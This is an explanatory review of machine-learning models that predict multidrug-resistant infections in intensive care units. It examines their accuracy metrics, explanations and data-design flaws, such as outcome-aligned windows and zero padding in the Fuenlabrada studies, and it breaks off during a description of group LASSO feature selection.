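# Interpretable machine learning for predicting antimicrobial resistance in intensive care, and what clinicians can check

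## Resistant infections in intensive care and the case for predicting them

Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is the ability of a microbe to survive a drug that used to kill or stop it. It is a serious problem in intensive care units (ICUs), where doctors often have to choose an antibiotic days before laboratory results show whether it will work. To give doctors information sooner, several research groups have trained machine learning models, which learn statistical patterns from past cases, to estimate the chance of finding a resistant microbe from a patient's hospital record. Many of these groups also try to show how the model reached its estimate, so that clinicians can judge the reasoning before acting on the result. Accurate predictions don't guarantee that clinicians can do this.

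Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimate that 1.14 million deaths worldwide in 2021 were attributable to bacterial AMR and 4.71 million were associated with it. The first figure is the number of deaths that would have been avoided if every resistant infection had been treatable, and the second is the number that would have been avoided if those infections had never happened.

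### How resistance arises and spreads in a unit

*From Data to Action* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways bacteria resist antibiotics. They make enzymes that break the drug down, alter the molecule it targets, let less of it through the cell membrane, or pump it back out. Bacteria pass resistance genes to their offspring and can also transfer them to neighbouring bacteria. Much of this transfer happens through plasmids, small pieces of DNA that often carry several resistance genes, so a bacterium can become resistant to several drugs at once.

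Antibiotics select for resistance by killing susceptible bacteria, which leaves resistant ones room to grow. *Management of Multidrug-Resistant Infections in ICUs* (Chandrashekar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that they also reduce the harmless gut bacteria that normally keep new bacteria from settling. Few places use antibiotics as heavily as ICUs. *Antibiotic stewardship and nosocomial infection prevention in critically ill patients* reports that of 15,165 ICU patients in EPIC III, an international survey, 54% had a suspected infection and 70% were on at least one antibiotic. Catheters and breathing tubes further expose patients to infection by bypassing the skin and the airway's defences. Bacteria also form biofilms on these devices, layered communities inside a protective matrix that drugs penetrate poorly.

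The 2012 international definitions, given in full in *From Host Response to Microbiological Risk*, classify a bacterium as multidrug-resistant (MDR) when it has acquired non-susceptibility to at least one drug in three or more antimicrobial categories. Drugs that never worked against the species don't count. The definitions were meant to be interim, and research groups apply them with some freedom. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), who built models on ICU records from Beijing and Boston, follow the three-category rule but count every methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) as MDR, as the 2012 experts advised. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Multidrug-Resistant Organisms Infections*, use a list of named organisms instead. The patients counted as having MDR infections may therefore differ somewhat between papers.

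A patient is colonised when such a microbe lives on the skin or in the gut or airway without causing disease, and infected when it causes disease. Colonisation matters because it strongly predicts later infection and because carriers are a reservoir from which the microbe can spread to others. Sagers, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Using electronic health records to assess the relationship between colonization pressure*, describe the usual cycle, in which a carrier contaminates the hands and clothing of staff, the equipment and the surfaces of the room. The microbe then reaches a new patient, often on somebody's hands, and that patient becomes the next reservoir.

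Their study also examined colonisation pressure, the prevalence of an organism among the patients already on the ward. Sagers and colleagues compared 14,923 patients who acquired an organism in a large American hospital system with 28,480 matched controls. Each unit of pressure from drug-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* was associated with 29% higher odds of acquiring it. A unit was between one and four ward-mates with the organism, depending on how long ago they had tested positive. *The importance of colonization pressure in multiresistant Acinetobacter baumannii acquisition*, an earlier study of a Greek ICU, also linked higher pressure to acquiring that organism, another common ICU pathogen. Pressure from vancomycin-resistant enterococci, however, was not associated with acquiring them. Despite the associations found for other organisms, when the American group trained models on colonisation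 pressure and a score of each patient's other illnesses, the models did only slightly better than guessing.

### From blood sample to antibiogram

A culture grows the microbe from a sample, and an antibiogram then tests which drugs still work against it. For a suspected bloodstream infection, a nurse fills several bottles with blood, preferably before the first dose of antibiotic. In *Real-life evaluation of BioFire® BCID2 and Vitek® REVEAL™ for Gram-negative bloodstream infections*, Benyahia, Roger and colleagues (2026) timed the next steps for 50 ICU patients at Nîmes University Hospital in France. The bottles took a median of 3.5 hours to reach the laboratory, although it was in the same building and open day and night. An incubator there kept them warm and detected growth 17 hours after the blood draw.

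Within about an hour of that signal, a technician can stain a drop of the fluid and see the broad type of bacterium under a microscope. This narrows the choice of drug but does not directly measure resistance. Naming the species and testing for resistance depend on growing more bacteria. *Rapid Microbiological Diagnostics for Sepsis* (Harrison, Sohani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a traditional laboratory the final species name comes 24 to 48 hours after the bottle turns positive, and the final antibiogram at roughly 48 to 72 hours. The usual method at Nîmes was faster because staff did not wait for separate colonies. They spread fluid from the bottle onto plates, laid antibiotic discs on top, and after 16 to 24 hours measured the clear ring around each disc where no bacteria had grown. The antibiogram arrived a median of 26 hours after the positive signal, or about 43 hours after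 the draw if the medians are added together.

The report lists a letter for each drug. EUCAST's *Definitions of S, I and R*, the European standard, uses S when a standard dose will very probably succeed and R when the microbe is resistant. The letter I, which is easy to misread as "intermediate", means that treatment will very probably succeed if more of the drug reaches the site of infection.

Newer tests shorten the wait. At Nîmes, a gene panel identified the species in 4 hours and a rapid antibiogram took 11, which still puts the result more than a day after the draw. Both tests also missed some resistance. The gene panel found no resistance genes in the 50 samples, yet eight of the bacteria were MDR through mechanisms that the panel does not cover. Among the Enterobacterales, the order of bacteria that includes *E. coli*, the rapid antibiogram reported 6 of 78 resistant results as susceptible,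 which is the dangerous kind of error. Of the 94 patients first considered for the study, 44 were excluded, most often because the machine could not handle the species of bacteria or because more than one species grew.

### The decisions that cannot wait

Sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to an infection, kills 20 to 30% of those who have it, and in septic shock early treatment with a suitable drug saves lives. Doctors therefore start antibiotics on a guess, which they call empirical therapy. A narrow drug may miss a resistant microbe, while a broad one covers more possibilities but favours resistant strains in this patient and, through the routes above, in the next. Frandeș, Azamfirei and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction*, describe an "uncertainty spiral" in which doubt leads to broad prescribing, which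 breeds resistance and makes the next guess harder. They also report that in bloodstream infections with Enterobacterales, a model's advice could have raised the share of patients on a beta-lactam (the penicillin family and its relatives) that worked from 70% to 79%. This figure was calculated from past cases, so doctors using the model might not have achieved the same gain.

The other decision is whether to isolate the patient, with gloves, gowns and if possible a separate room, before anyone knows whether the patient carries resistant bacteria. Spain's "Zero Resistance" programme, which began in 2013, recommends a checklist of risk factors on admission to the ICU. In the hospital studied in *Risk factors for colonization and infection by multiresistant bacteria* (Carvalho Brugger, Gavilan Rabell and colleagues, 2015), staff swabbed every patient and put those with a risk factor under contact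 precautions. *Machine Learning Models to Establish the Risk of Being a Carrier*, a later Spanish study, points out that a checklist gives every risk factor the same weight, although some matter more than others. It also reports a group of patients who had no identifiable risk factor to justify isolation. The study argues that the number of needless isolations a unit should accept to catch one more carrier depends on how common carriers are in that unit.

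### Three different prediction tasks

Papers in this field use similar titles for problems that differ in what the model is given and in which decision it could inform.

A model can follow a patient through an ICU stay and estimate whether a multidrug-resistant (MDR) microbe will appear. *Early Detection of Multidrug Resistance Using Multivariate Time Series Analysis* (Escudero-Arnanz, Marques and colleagues, 2025) does this with the records of more than 3,300 patients at the University Hospital of Fuenlabrada, near Madrid. The paper describes 18% of patients as having MDR infections, but its label requires only one positive MDR culture during the stay, which alone does not separate patients who are ill from those who are merely colonised. Such a forecast could prompt closer surveillance or earlier isolation, but it does not identify the microbe, so by itself it is a poor guide to which drug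 to give.

The Spanish carrier study predicts *carriage at admission*, meaning whether the patient is bringing the microbe in. This prediction helps clinicians decide whether to isolate the patient on arrival. Li and colleagues make a similar prediction. They use data from the 24 hours either side of ICU admission to predict the results of samples from the first 48 hours, and they pool colonisation with infection.

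Some models predict which drugs will fail against a bacterium that has already been sampled, to give the laboratory its antibiogram sooner. The models use the bacterium's genome or its mass spectrum (a profile of its proteins by weight). The prediction directly informs the choice of antibiotic, but it can't be made until there is a sample to analyse.

A high score on one of these tasks is not evidence that a model will do well on another, because predicting resistance from a bacterium's genes is a different kind of problem from predicting it from days on a ventilator and the state of the ward.

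### How to read the accuracy figures

Most of these models output a risk between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the risk into an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of MDR patients for whom the alarm goes off. Specificity is the share of other patients for whom it stays silent. Neither measure is enough to judge a model by itself. Of the six models that Zhao and colleagues compared, the one with the highest specificity (88%) had a sensitivity of 25%. It raised few false alarms because it raised few alarms overall. Their preferred model reached 75% and 79%.

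At that sensitivity and specificity, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common MDR is. In Zhao and colleagues' data, where 45% of patients had an MDR infection, about three in four alarms would be correct. If the same sensitivity and specificity held in a unit where 18% of patients are affected, as at Fuenlabrada, more than half the alarms would be false. Of 1,000 patients in such a unit, 180 would have MDR and the model would flag 134 of them, but it would also flag 174 of the 820 without MDR.

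ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does away with the threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen MDR patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without MDR, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(risk of MDR patient > risk of non-MDR patient) + ½ P(the two risks are equal)

On a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%, Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues report 81%. The models built on colonisation pressure scored between 56% and 63%. Li and colleagues' models scored 78.6% in Beijing and 74.4% in Boston on later patients from the same hospital, but the scores fell to 63.8% and 61.5% when they tested each model on the other hospital's patients.

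A model can rank patients well and still get the size of the risk wrong. Halve every prediction and the ROC AUC does not move. Calibration is the missing property: of the patients given a 30% risk, about 30% should turn out to have MDR. A common check fits the line

logit(observed risk) = a + b · logit(predicted risk), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and good calibration means a near 0 and b near 1. For the Boston model, Li and colleagues report a = −0.62 and b = 1.09. Put a prediction of 30% through that line and the observed risk comes out at about 18%. A likely reason is that MDR had become rarer, falling from 9.8% of patients in the training years to 6.0% in the later ones.

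The same paper reports Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for MDR, 0 for none). It presents Boston's lower score of 0.055 as a sign of lower error than Beijing's 0.102, but this makes the Boston model look better than it is. MDR occurred in 6% of Boston patients, so predicting a 6% risk for every patient would have scored 0.056.

### What an explanation explains

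Explanations are meant to show how a model arrived at its answer, which none of these measures does. A global explanation describes which variables matter across all patients, and in which direction. A local explanation accounts for one patient's prediction. Zhao and colleagues produce both with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the variables that went into it. Across their patients, longer use of a urinary catheter and longer antibiotic treatment raised the predicted risk, as a doctor would expect. But for the one patient they present in detail, they report that prolonged catheterisation and antibiotic use lowered the predicted risk to 30%, below the threshold for an alarm.

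A clinician who saw only the global explanation would not have guessed this patient's local one, and a clinician who saw the local one might well think it wrong. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what clinicians already believe, which can be judged against the established risk factors. It is faithful if it describes what the model actually computes. This patient's explanation is implausible but may be perfectly faithful, in which case the model itself is odd. Conversely, a reassuring list of familiar risk factors may misdescribe how the model reached its prediction. A doctor can judge plausibility at the bedside, but checking faithfulness requires access to the model and a test.

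Researchers in this field nonetheless tend to treat interpretability as a condition of clinical use. Zhao and colleagues argue that complex "black box" models make healthcare staff sceptical, and that clinicians need transparent outputs to manage patients. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues complain that most earlier deep learning models for MDR could not identify the risk factors behind a prediction, which a unit might act on. Both groups assume this need. The Fuenlabrada group then supports its own method by saying that the results confirm existing medical findings, which is evidence of plausibility.

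## How a patient's record becomes training data

An explanation can only include variables that researchers gave the model. Before training, they choose those variables, the days of each stay to include, and the criteria for counting a patient as having an MDR microbe. The group working with the University Hospital of Fuenlabrada has made different choices in different papers. Some of these choices can make MDR patients look different from other patients for reasons unrelated to infection.

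### What the Fuenlabrada records contain

The records come from intensive care stays between January 2004 and February 2020. The researchers divide each stay into 24-hour slots and arrange it as a grid, with one row per feature and one column per day. Patient i's grid is the matrix Xᵢ, with F rows and T columns, and the patient's label yᵢ is 1 for MDR and 0 otherwise.

The basic set, which Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues used in 2025, has 49 rows. One row has a 1 for each day the patient was on a ventilator. Another 23 rows mark the days the patient received each family of antibiotics, such as carbapenems, which work against a very wide range of bacteria, and third-generation cephalosporins, a common early choice. These rows don't record the dose or the reason for the drug. The other 25 rows describe the co-patients, the other people in the unit on the same day: how many there were, how many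 had MDR bacteria, and how many were taking antibiotics from each of the 23 families.

The count of MDR co-patients is a rough measure of colonisation pressure. It is unclear from the published descriptions when a co-patient is added to the count. An antibiogram takes about two days, so if the group counted co-patients from the day they were sampled, the training data would include results that staff did not yet have.

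Other papers add to these inputs. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (Martínez-Agüero, Marques and colleagues, 2024) adds the patient's earlier cultures. Six rows each count the cultures that grew one of six kinds of bacteria that can become MDR, and a seventh counts everything else. None of these earlier cultures was MDR, because the task is to predict the first one that is. The paper also adds eight facts fixed at admission, including age, a severity score called SAPS-3, and the year.

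A few months later, Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues added details of daily care, such as transfusions, sedation, artificial feeding and organ failure, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024). *Explainable Spatio-Temporal GCNNs for Irregular Multivariate Time Series* (2024) uses the largest set, with 80 features that also include catheter type and insertion site.

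The group leaves out treatment before intensive care, a choice it justified in 2025 by its focus on resistance that patients acquire in the unit. A patient who spent two weeks on carbapenems in another ward therefore looks the same in the data on the first day as a patient who had never taken them.

### Who counts as a case

The hospital and the years are almost the same across the papers, but the number of MDR cases ranges from 433 to 628. *On the Use of Time Series Kernel and Dimensionality Reduction*, a short workshop paper by Escudero-Arnanz, Rodríguez-Álvarez and colleagues (2021), reports the highest count. *Interpretable clinical time-series modeling with intelligent feature selection*, by Martínez-Agüero, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), reports the lowest.

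| Paper | Records | MDR cases | Share | What makes a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues, 2021 | 3,476 patients | 628 | 18.1% | First MDR culture, with no criteria listed |
| Martínez-Agüero and colleagues, 2022 | 3,178 patients | 433 | 13.6% | Separate rules for different bacteria, leaving out cases found in the first 24 hours |
| Martínez-Agüero and colleagues, February 2024 | 3,158 stays | 605 | 19.2% | First MDR culture, from six kinds of bacteria |
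| Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues, July 2024 | 3,502 patients | 548 | 15.6% | First MDR culture, with some bacteria always counting as MDR |
| *Explainable Spatio-Temporal GCNNs*, November 2024 | 3,502 patients | 548 | 15.6% | First MDR culture, with a positive label if it falls within 14 days |
| Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues, 2025 | 3,310 patients | 597 | 18.0% | Resistance to at least one drug in three or more categories |

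In 2022 the group started with 3,470 patients, of whom 627 had MDR. It excluded patients without MDR who stayed less than 24 hours, and MDR patients whose resistance was detected in the first 24 hours. The second exclusion removed 194 patients, or 31% of the MDR cases, most of whom had probably brought the microbe with them. *Machine Learning Models to Establish the Risk of Being a Carrier* counts a patient as a carrier on admission if any sample from the first 48 hours contains MDR bacteria. The Fuenlabrada group's 2025 paper includes patients whose resistance was detected in that period, although its stated subject is resistance acquired in the unit.

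The bacterial criteria changed as well. In 2022, *Pseudomonas* counted as MDR if it resisted at least three of six drug families, and enterococci if they resisted vancomycin. *Acinetobacter* and *Stenotrophomonas* counted whatever the antibiogram showed. This last rule is broader than the 2012 international definitions, which exclude intrinsic resistance. For *Staphylococcus aureus*, the criterion is resistance to "OXA". The paper's list of abbreviations defines this as oxazolidinones, a family of last-resort drugs, but it probably means oxacillin, the drug usually used to test for MRSA.

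The February 2024 figures are for stays, not individual people, because some of the 2,784 patients were readmitted and the researchers treated each readmission as a new patient. They then divided the data at random into training and test sets. Unless they kept each person's stays in the same set, the model may have been tested on some of the patients it was trained on.

### Two invented patients

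Most of the group's models need the same number of days of data for every patient. In 2022 the researchers tried windows of three to six days, and in 2025 they used seven. In both papers, an MDR patient's window ends on the day of the first MDR culture. Patients without MDR have no such day, so their window starts at admission.

Imagine two patients, A and B, who receive exactly the same care for ten days. Each takes a third-generation cephalosporin on days 1 to 4 and a carbapenem from day 5 on. Each goes onto a ventilator on day 4 and stays on it. The only difference is that A has a first MDR culture on day 10 and B never has one. The model receives the following:

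| Window | Patient | Days shown | On ventilator | Cephalosporin | Carbapenem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days (2022) | A, MDR | 6 to 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 days (2022) | B, no MDR | 1 to 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 days (2025) | A, MDR | 4 to 10 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 7 days (2025) | B, no MDR | 1 to 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

A model trained on many such pairs would learn to associate ventilation and carbapenems with MDR, and cephalosporins with its absence. Nothing in the patients' care supports these associations, which arise because the model compares the later part of one stay with the beginning of another.

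The real data show a similar pattern. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues found in 2022 that MDR patients more often received carbapenems, glycopeptides (the family of vancomycin) and antifungals, while other patients more often received penicillins. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues found in 2021 that patients without MDR generally took fewer antibiotics, except for penicillins and third-generation cephalosporins. The window rule would produce such differences if doctors tend to start with one set of drugs and move on to another. But carbapenems also select for resistant bacteria, so some of the difference may be a real effect of the drugs, and data in this form can't separate the two causes.

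In the 2025 design, an MDR patient's window ends on the day of the positive culture, 24 to 48 hours before the laboratory identifies the resistance. Doctors often take a culture because the patient looks infected, and may start a broader antibiotic the same day. A carbapenem recorded on that day can therefore be a response to the infection the model is supposed to predict. Drug safety researchers call this protopathic bias, which *Medication safety research by observational study design* describes as early symptoms of an outcome leading to the exposure. Patient B's window ends on day 7, whether or not anything notable happened that day.

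Doctors also cannot follow the rule at the bedside. Suppose a doctor wants a prediction on day 9 for a patient with no MDR culture so far. The rule uses days 3 to 9 for MDR patients and days 1 to 7 for everyone else, so the doctor would need to know which group the patient belongs to before choosing the input for the prediction.

### Zeros at the wrong end

Many patients don't have enough days of data to fill the window. In the 2022 data, half the MDR patients had their first MDR culture before the fifth day, and the median stay for patients without MDR was four days. The researchers fill the empty columns with zeros, a step called zero padding.

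Now suppose that A's MDR culture comes on day 2 and that B goes home on day 2. Under the 2025 rule A's window has to end with the culture, so the five zero columns come first. B's window has to start with admission, so the zeros come last:

- A: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, day 1, day 2
- B: day 1, day 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

A model can distinguish these patients without using any treatment data. The number of co-patients makes this especially easy, because an intensive care unit is almost never empty, so a zero in that row nearly always marks padding. In 2022 the group avoided this clue by putting the zeros first for both kinds of patient.

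Padding seems to explain some published results. In 2021 Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues, who already used the seven-day rule, drew a map on which patients with similar records lie close together. A cluster of about 160 patients stood apart, and 139 of them were MDR patients found in the first 48 hours. The team suggested the method could help staff isolate such patients before the culture result arrives. But under the window rule these patients' records start with at least four or five columns of zeros, which no patient without MDR has, so they would stand apart even if their treatment had been ordinary.

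The 2025 paper has a cluster of 155 patients, 95% of whom have MDR. They account for about a third of the MDR patients in that training sample. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues describe the cluster's members as older and more severely ill, and note that the clustering method had no access to age or severity. This is a fair point, but padding could still explain the cluster. People who arrive with an MDR microbe may well be older and sicker, so a method that grouped patients by their padding zeros could pick out a group with those traits.

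The difference in accuracy between the 2022 and 2025 studies is another hint. In 2025, a plain neural network that received the padded week as one long list of numbers reached a ROC AUC of 79.9%, which the paper describes as surprising. In 2022, the same kind of network reached at most 64.6% on five-day windows, where the zeros came first for every patient and the earliest cases were absent. The comparison is only suggestive because the window length and the MDR criteria also changed.

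### A known weakness of case-control studies

A case-control study compares people who have an outcome with people who don't. *A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective database studies* explains that the aim is to find out whether the first group had been exposed to something more often. The 2022 and 2025 windows follow the same logic, since the researchers look back from the outcome in one group, while the other group has no outcome to look back from.

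*Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes a bias that arises when the period under study doesn't represent the data clinicians have while making a diagnosis, so that features close to the outcome get too much weight. Yuan and colleagues found examples in the medical literature of exaggerated effects, false-negative predictions and results that failed to replicate. Patient A could become a false negative because a model that has learned what the last days before an MDR culture look like may give A a low risk on day 3, when a warning would be most useful.

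The effects of alignment described here are inferences from the published window rules. Measuring them would require retraining the models with both groups aligned in the same way. In their 2025 discussion, Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues list as limitations the use of a single hospital, possible bias from past changes in practice, and the difficulty of real-time use while a patient's record is still growing. The last limitation is related to the alignment problem, but they don't mention that the two groups have different reference points, and they present the fixed seven days as a way of "ensuring temporal alignment".

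### Starting everyone at admission

The February 2024 design removes much of the problem. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues start every series at admission and use at most the first 14 days. Within that limit, an MDR patient's series stops at the culture, and any other patient's stops when the patient leaves the unit. Patients A and B in the original example, who received identical care for ten days, now give the model identical data. If A's culture came on day 20, the model would receive only the first 14 days of data, so its prediction would be a real forecast.

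The two series still end differently. Suppose B comes off the ventilator on day 12 and leaves on day 13. B's series then ends with a recovery, while A's ends in the middle of an illness, and the network makes its prediction on the last day. The paper also defines the end of an MDR series as the slot in which the culture "was identified as AMR", the group's term for MDR at the time. Taken literally, that slot is about two days after the sample was taken. By then doctors may have seen early results and changed the treatment.

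In July 2024 the group switched to making a prediction for every day. The label is 0 until the MDR culture and then 1 for up to 14 days, because the hospital isolates MDR patients for that long. The researchers wanted to follow risk over time, but the labels after the culture describe something that has already happened. If a patient has an MDR culture on day 3 and stays two weeks, 12 of the 14 daily labels are positive, and 11 of those are for days after the culture. By the later days, the staff know about the microbe and are treating the patient accordingly.

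Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues report a ROC AUC for this design that is averaged over all these days, so it mixes forecasting with recognizing known cases. They also found that the sensitivity of their basic network rose as stays went on, and concluded that longer stays give the model more information. Sensitivity may also have risen because more of the positive patients had already had their MDR culture by then. Scoring only the days before the culture would show how much of the performance is forecasting.

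The November paper again uses one label per stay, with data from the first 14 days. Its description of the data doesn't make clear whether the input includes an MDR patient's days after the culture.

Newer work from elsewhere uses reference points that don't depend on the outcome. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) predicts events in children's antibiotic treatment, such as a switch from a drip to another route. Each data window covers the 24 hours before the start of a day, whatever happens to the child afterwards, so a doctor on a morning round would have the same data as the model.

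*ARMD-Predict* (2026) uses records from four American academic medical centres. Each of its 7.3 million examples pairs one culture with one antibiotic. Resistant and susceptible examples both start from a culture, so neither group is closer to the time when infection was suspected. However, a model trained this way can't learn anything about patients who were never sampled, and those patients matter for decisions about isolation.

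### What a missing value gives away

A zero in the ventilator row can mean that the patient was breathing unaided or that the patient wasn't in the unit. In 2022 Martínez-Agüero and colleagues compared three ways of handling this. The first was to pad short stays with zeros and accept the ambiguity. The second was to drop patients with too few days, but with six-day windows this reduced the balanced training set from 447 patients to 234. The third was to add a mask, an extra row that holds 1 for days in the unit and 0 for the rest, which gave slightly better results on average.

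When they used padding or a mask, the researchers also excluded patients who had neither taken an antibiotic nor been on a ventilator during the window. The window rule therefore affected which patients stayed in the study as well as which days of data the model received.

The July 2024 paper gives each feature its own mask Mᵢ, with a 1 wherever a value exists, and calculates

masked input = Xᵢ ⊙ Mᵢ,

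where ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. This calculation alone doesn't solve the problem. A drug that the patient didn't receive gives 0 × 1 = 0, and a missing value gives 0 as well. The network has to receive the mask separately, or skip the missing entries, to know which is which. The paediatric benchmark gives its models three things: the values, a mask, and the time of each observation.

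Gaps in a patient's record are informative because staff measure and test more when a patient worries them. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues note that values are usually missing for reasons connected with the patient's health or with decisions about care. A model can use the fact that somebody ordered a test even if the result is not in its data. This may improve its predictions, but they will then partly reflect what staff already suspected.

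Sometimes a test's presence in a patient's record reveals its result. *Prediction of Hospital Associated Infections During Continuous Hospital Stays* (2025) models sequences of MRSA tests using the records of more than 27,000 American patients. Screening tests appear in these records whether positive or negative, but cultures taken for clinical reasons appear only if they found MRSA, so every recorded clinical culture is positive.

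The earlier-culture rows at Fuenlabrada have a milder form of this problem. They count only cultures that grew something, so a zero may mean that the laboratory found nothing or that nobody sent a sample. In the July 2024 paper, *Stenotrophomonas* always counts as MDR, so it can never appear in these rows as an earlier, non-resistant culture.

### The screening change of June 2013

Until June 2013, staff at Fuenlabrada screened only high-risk patients on admission, using a checklist to choose them. From then on they screened every patient on admission, taking swabs from the nose, throat and rectum, and from wounds where relevant. Throughout the study period they also screened all patients in the unit every Tuesday.

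This affects which patients are recorded as having MDR. For example, a carrier with no risk factors might arrive on a Wednesday and leave the following Monday. Before the change, nobody would have swabbed this patient on arrival, and the patient would have left a day before the Tuesday round, so the record would show no MDR unless a doctor happened to order a culture. If the patient had stayed one more day, the Tuesday swab would have produced an MDR case on day 7, after a week of intensive care, and the carrier would look in the data like someone infected in the unit. After the change, the admission swabs would probably find the microbe, and the patient would be an MDR case on day 1.

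The change probably affected the co-patient rows too. Wider screening finds more carriers, so the count of MDR co-patients can rise even if MDR bacteria are no more common.

In 2025 Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues responded by giving patients from both periods proportional representation in the training data. This keeps one period from dominating, but it doesn't change the labels, so a carrier whom nobody swabbed in 2010 still counts as a patient without MDR. They also applied one definition of MDR to all the years, which makes the reading of antibiograms consistent but doesn't make up for missing cultures.

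A more direct check would be to compare results across the two periods. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* uses "temporal bias" in a second sense, for the effect of changes in medical practice over time, and suggests measuring it by testing a model on historical and current data. At Fuenlabrada, this could mean training a model on patients from before June 2013 and testing it on later patients.

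There is some evidence that the date matters. In February 2024, Martínez-Agüero and colleagues ran several methods for choosing features, and all of them kept the year of admission. The year could reflect a real change in how common MDR was over those 17 years, or staff may have become better at finding it. The year is also an awkward feature for a model meant for future patients, because their year of admission will never appear in the training data.

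## Feature selection: choosing what the model may use

After setting the windows and labels, researchers choose which rows of each patient's grid the model may use. This step, called feature selection, usually comes before the final training. The researchers keep the same rows for every patient and delete the rest.

A model with fewer features has fewer parameters to learn, which helps when only a few hundred patients had MDR. Clinicians can also read a short list. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues call selection a "pre-hoc" explanation because it comes before training, and they say it is popular in healthcare partly because it is simple. But 50 features can make 2⁵⁰ different lists, about a million billion, so nobody can try them all. Every method takes a shortcut, and the resulting list depends on which shortcut it takes.

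The Fuenlabrada group has published results for four feature selection methods. In 2022, Martínez-Agüero and colleagues compared bootstrap intervals, conditional mutual information and group LASSO, and in February 2024 they added permutation importance.

### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap method tests whether a feature's average differs between MDR patients and the rest. For one feature on one day of the window, the researchers follow these steps:

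1. Draw a random sample of MDR patients and an equally large sample of other patients, each half the size of the MDR group. The usual bootstrap puts each patient back after the draw, but the 2022 paper describes sampling without replacement, so nobody comes up twice in the same sample.
2. Calculate the difference in means, Δ = μ(MDR) − μ(non-MDR).
3. Repeat this 3,000 times and find the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.
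4. Count the day as relevant if that range excludes zero.

A feature stays on the list if more than half of its days are relevant, or at least three days in a five-day window. This rule is a weaker filter than it looks because a feature's days tend to be relevant or irrelevant together. For example, a patient on a ventilator on day 3 is usually still on it on day 4.

The 2022 paper's formula for time series is also odd because it uses the absolute difference. This can't be negative, so zero would almost always fall outside the range, and nearly every feature in regular use would pass. The group may well have used the signed difference in practice, as the rest of the description implies.

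### Greedy conditional mutual information

This method measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The mutual information between a feature x and the label y is the drop in the label's entropy once x is known, I(y; x) = H(y) − H(y | x). The conditional version measures what x adds when another feature z is already known:

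I(y; x | z) = H(x, z) + H(y, z) − H(x, y, z) − H(z)

Both of the papers by Martínez-Agüero and colleagues misprint this last formula. The version here follows Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues.

The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best next step and never revisits earlier choices. It first selects the feature with the highest mutual information, then repeatedly adds the feature with the highest conditional mutual information given those already selected, until it reaches a set number of features.

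Here is an invented example with eight patients and a single day of data:

| Number of patients | Ventilator | Sedation | Carbapenem | MDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Half the patients have MDR, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Three of the four ventilated patients have MDR, as does one of the other four. Each group therefore splits 3 to 1, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the ventilator row provides 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits of information. Sedation has the same values as ventilation in these patients, so it also provides 0.19 bits. Carbapenem provides no information, because half the patients have MDR both among those on the drug (one of two) and among those not on it (three of six).

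Suppose the search breaks the tie by choosing the ventilator. Sedation then adds 0 bits, because it repeats information already in the list. Carbapenem adds 0.81 bits, which is all the remaining uncertainty. Among ventilated patients, only the one on a carbapenem does not have MDR, and among the others, only the one on a carbapenem has it. The greedy search therefore selects ventilator and carbapenem.

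The bootstrap would give a different list. In a large sample with the same proportions, it would keep both ventilation and sedation, because each would differ by 50 percentage points between the groups. It would almost certainly drop carbapenem, which would have the same mean in both.

Conditional mutual information needs a lot of data. A yes-or-no feature over five days has 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, and four such features together have more than a million. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues had at most 1,696 training patients for five-day windows. Most of the patterns never occur, since people tend to stay on a treatment for several days, but the groups of patients with matching records still shrink quickly as features are added. Once each group contains a single patient, the label within it is certain, so no further feature can appear to add information.

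### Group LASSO

LASSO fits a linear model and charges a price for every coefficient that is not zero. The group version charges for a feature's whole row, so that all of its days stay or go together. Let xᵢ,f be patient i's row for feature f, and let α_f hold one coefficient for each of its T days. The method finds the coefficients that minimise

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σ_f xᵢ,f · α_f)² + λ Σ_f ‖α_f‖, where ‖α_f‖ = √(α_f,1² + … + α_f,T²).

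The first part is the prediction error and the second is the penalty. A row gets nonzero coefficients only if its combined correlation with what the other rows leave unexplained is greater than λ, so raising λ selects fewer rows. For a yes-or-no outcome such as MDR, researchers can replace the squared error with the error of a logistic regression.

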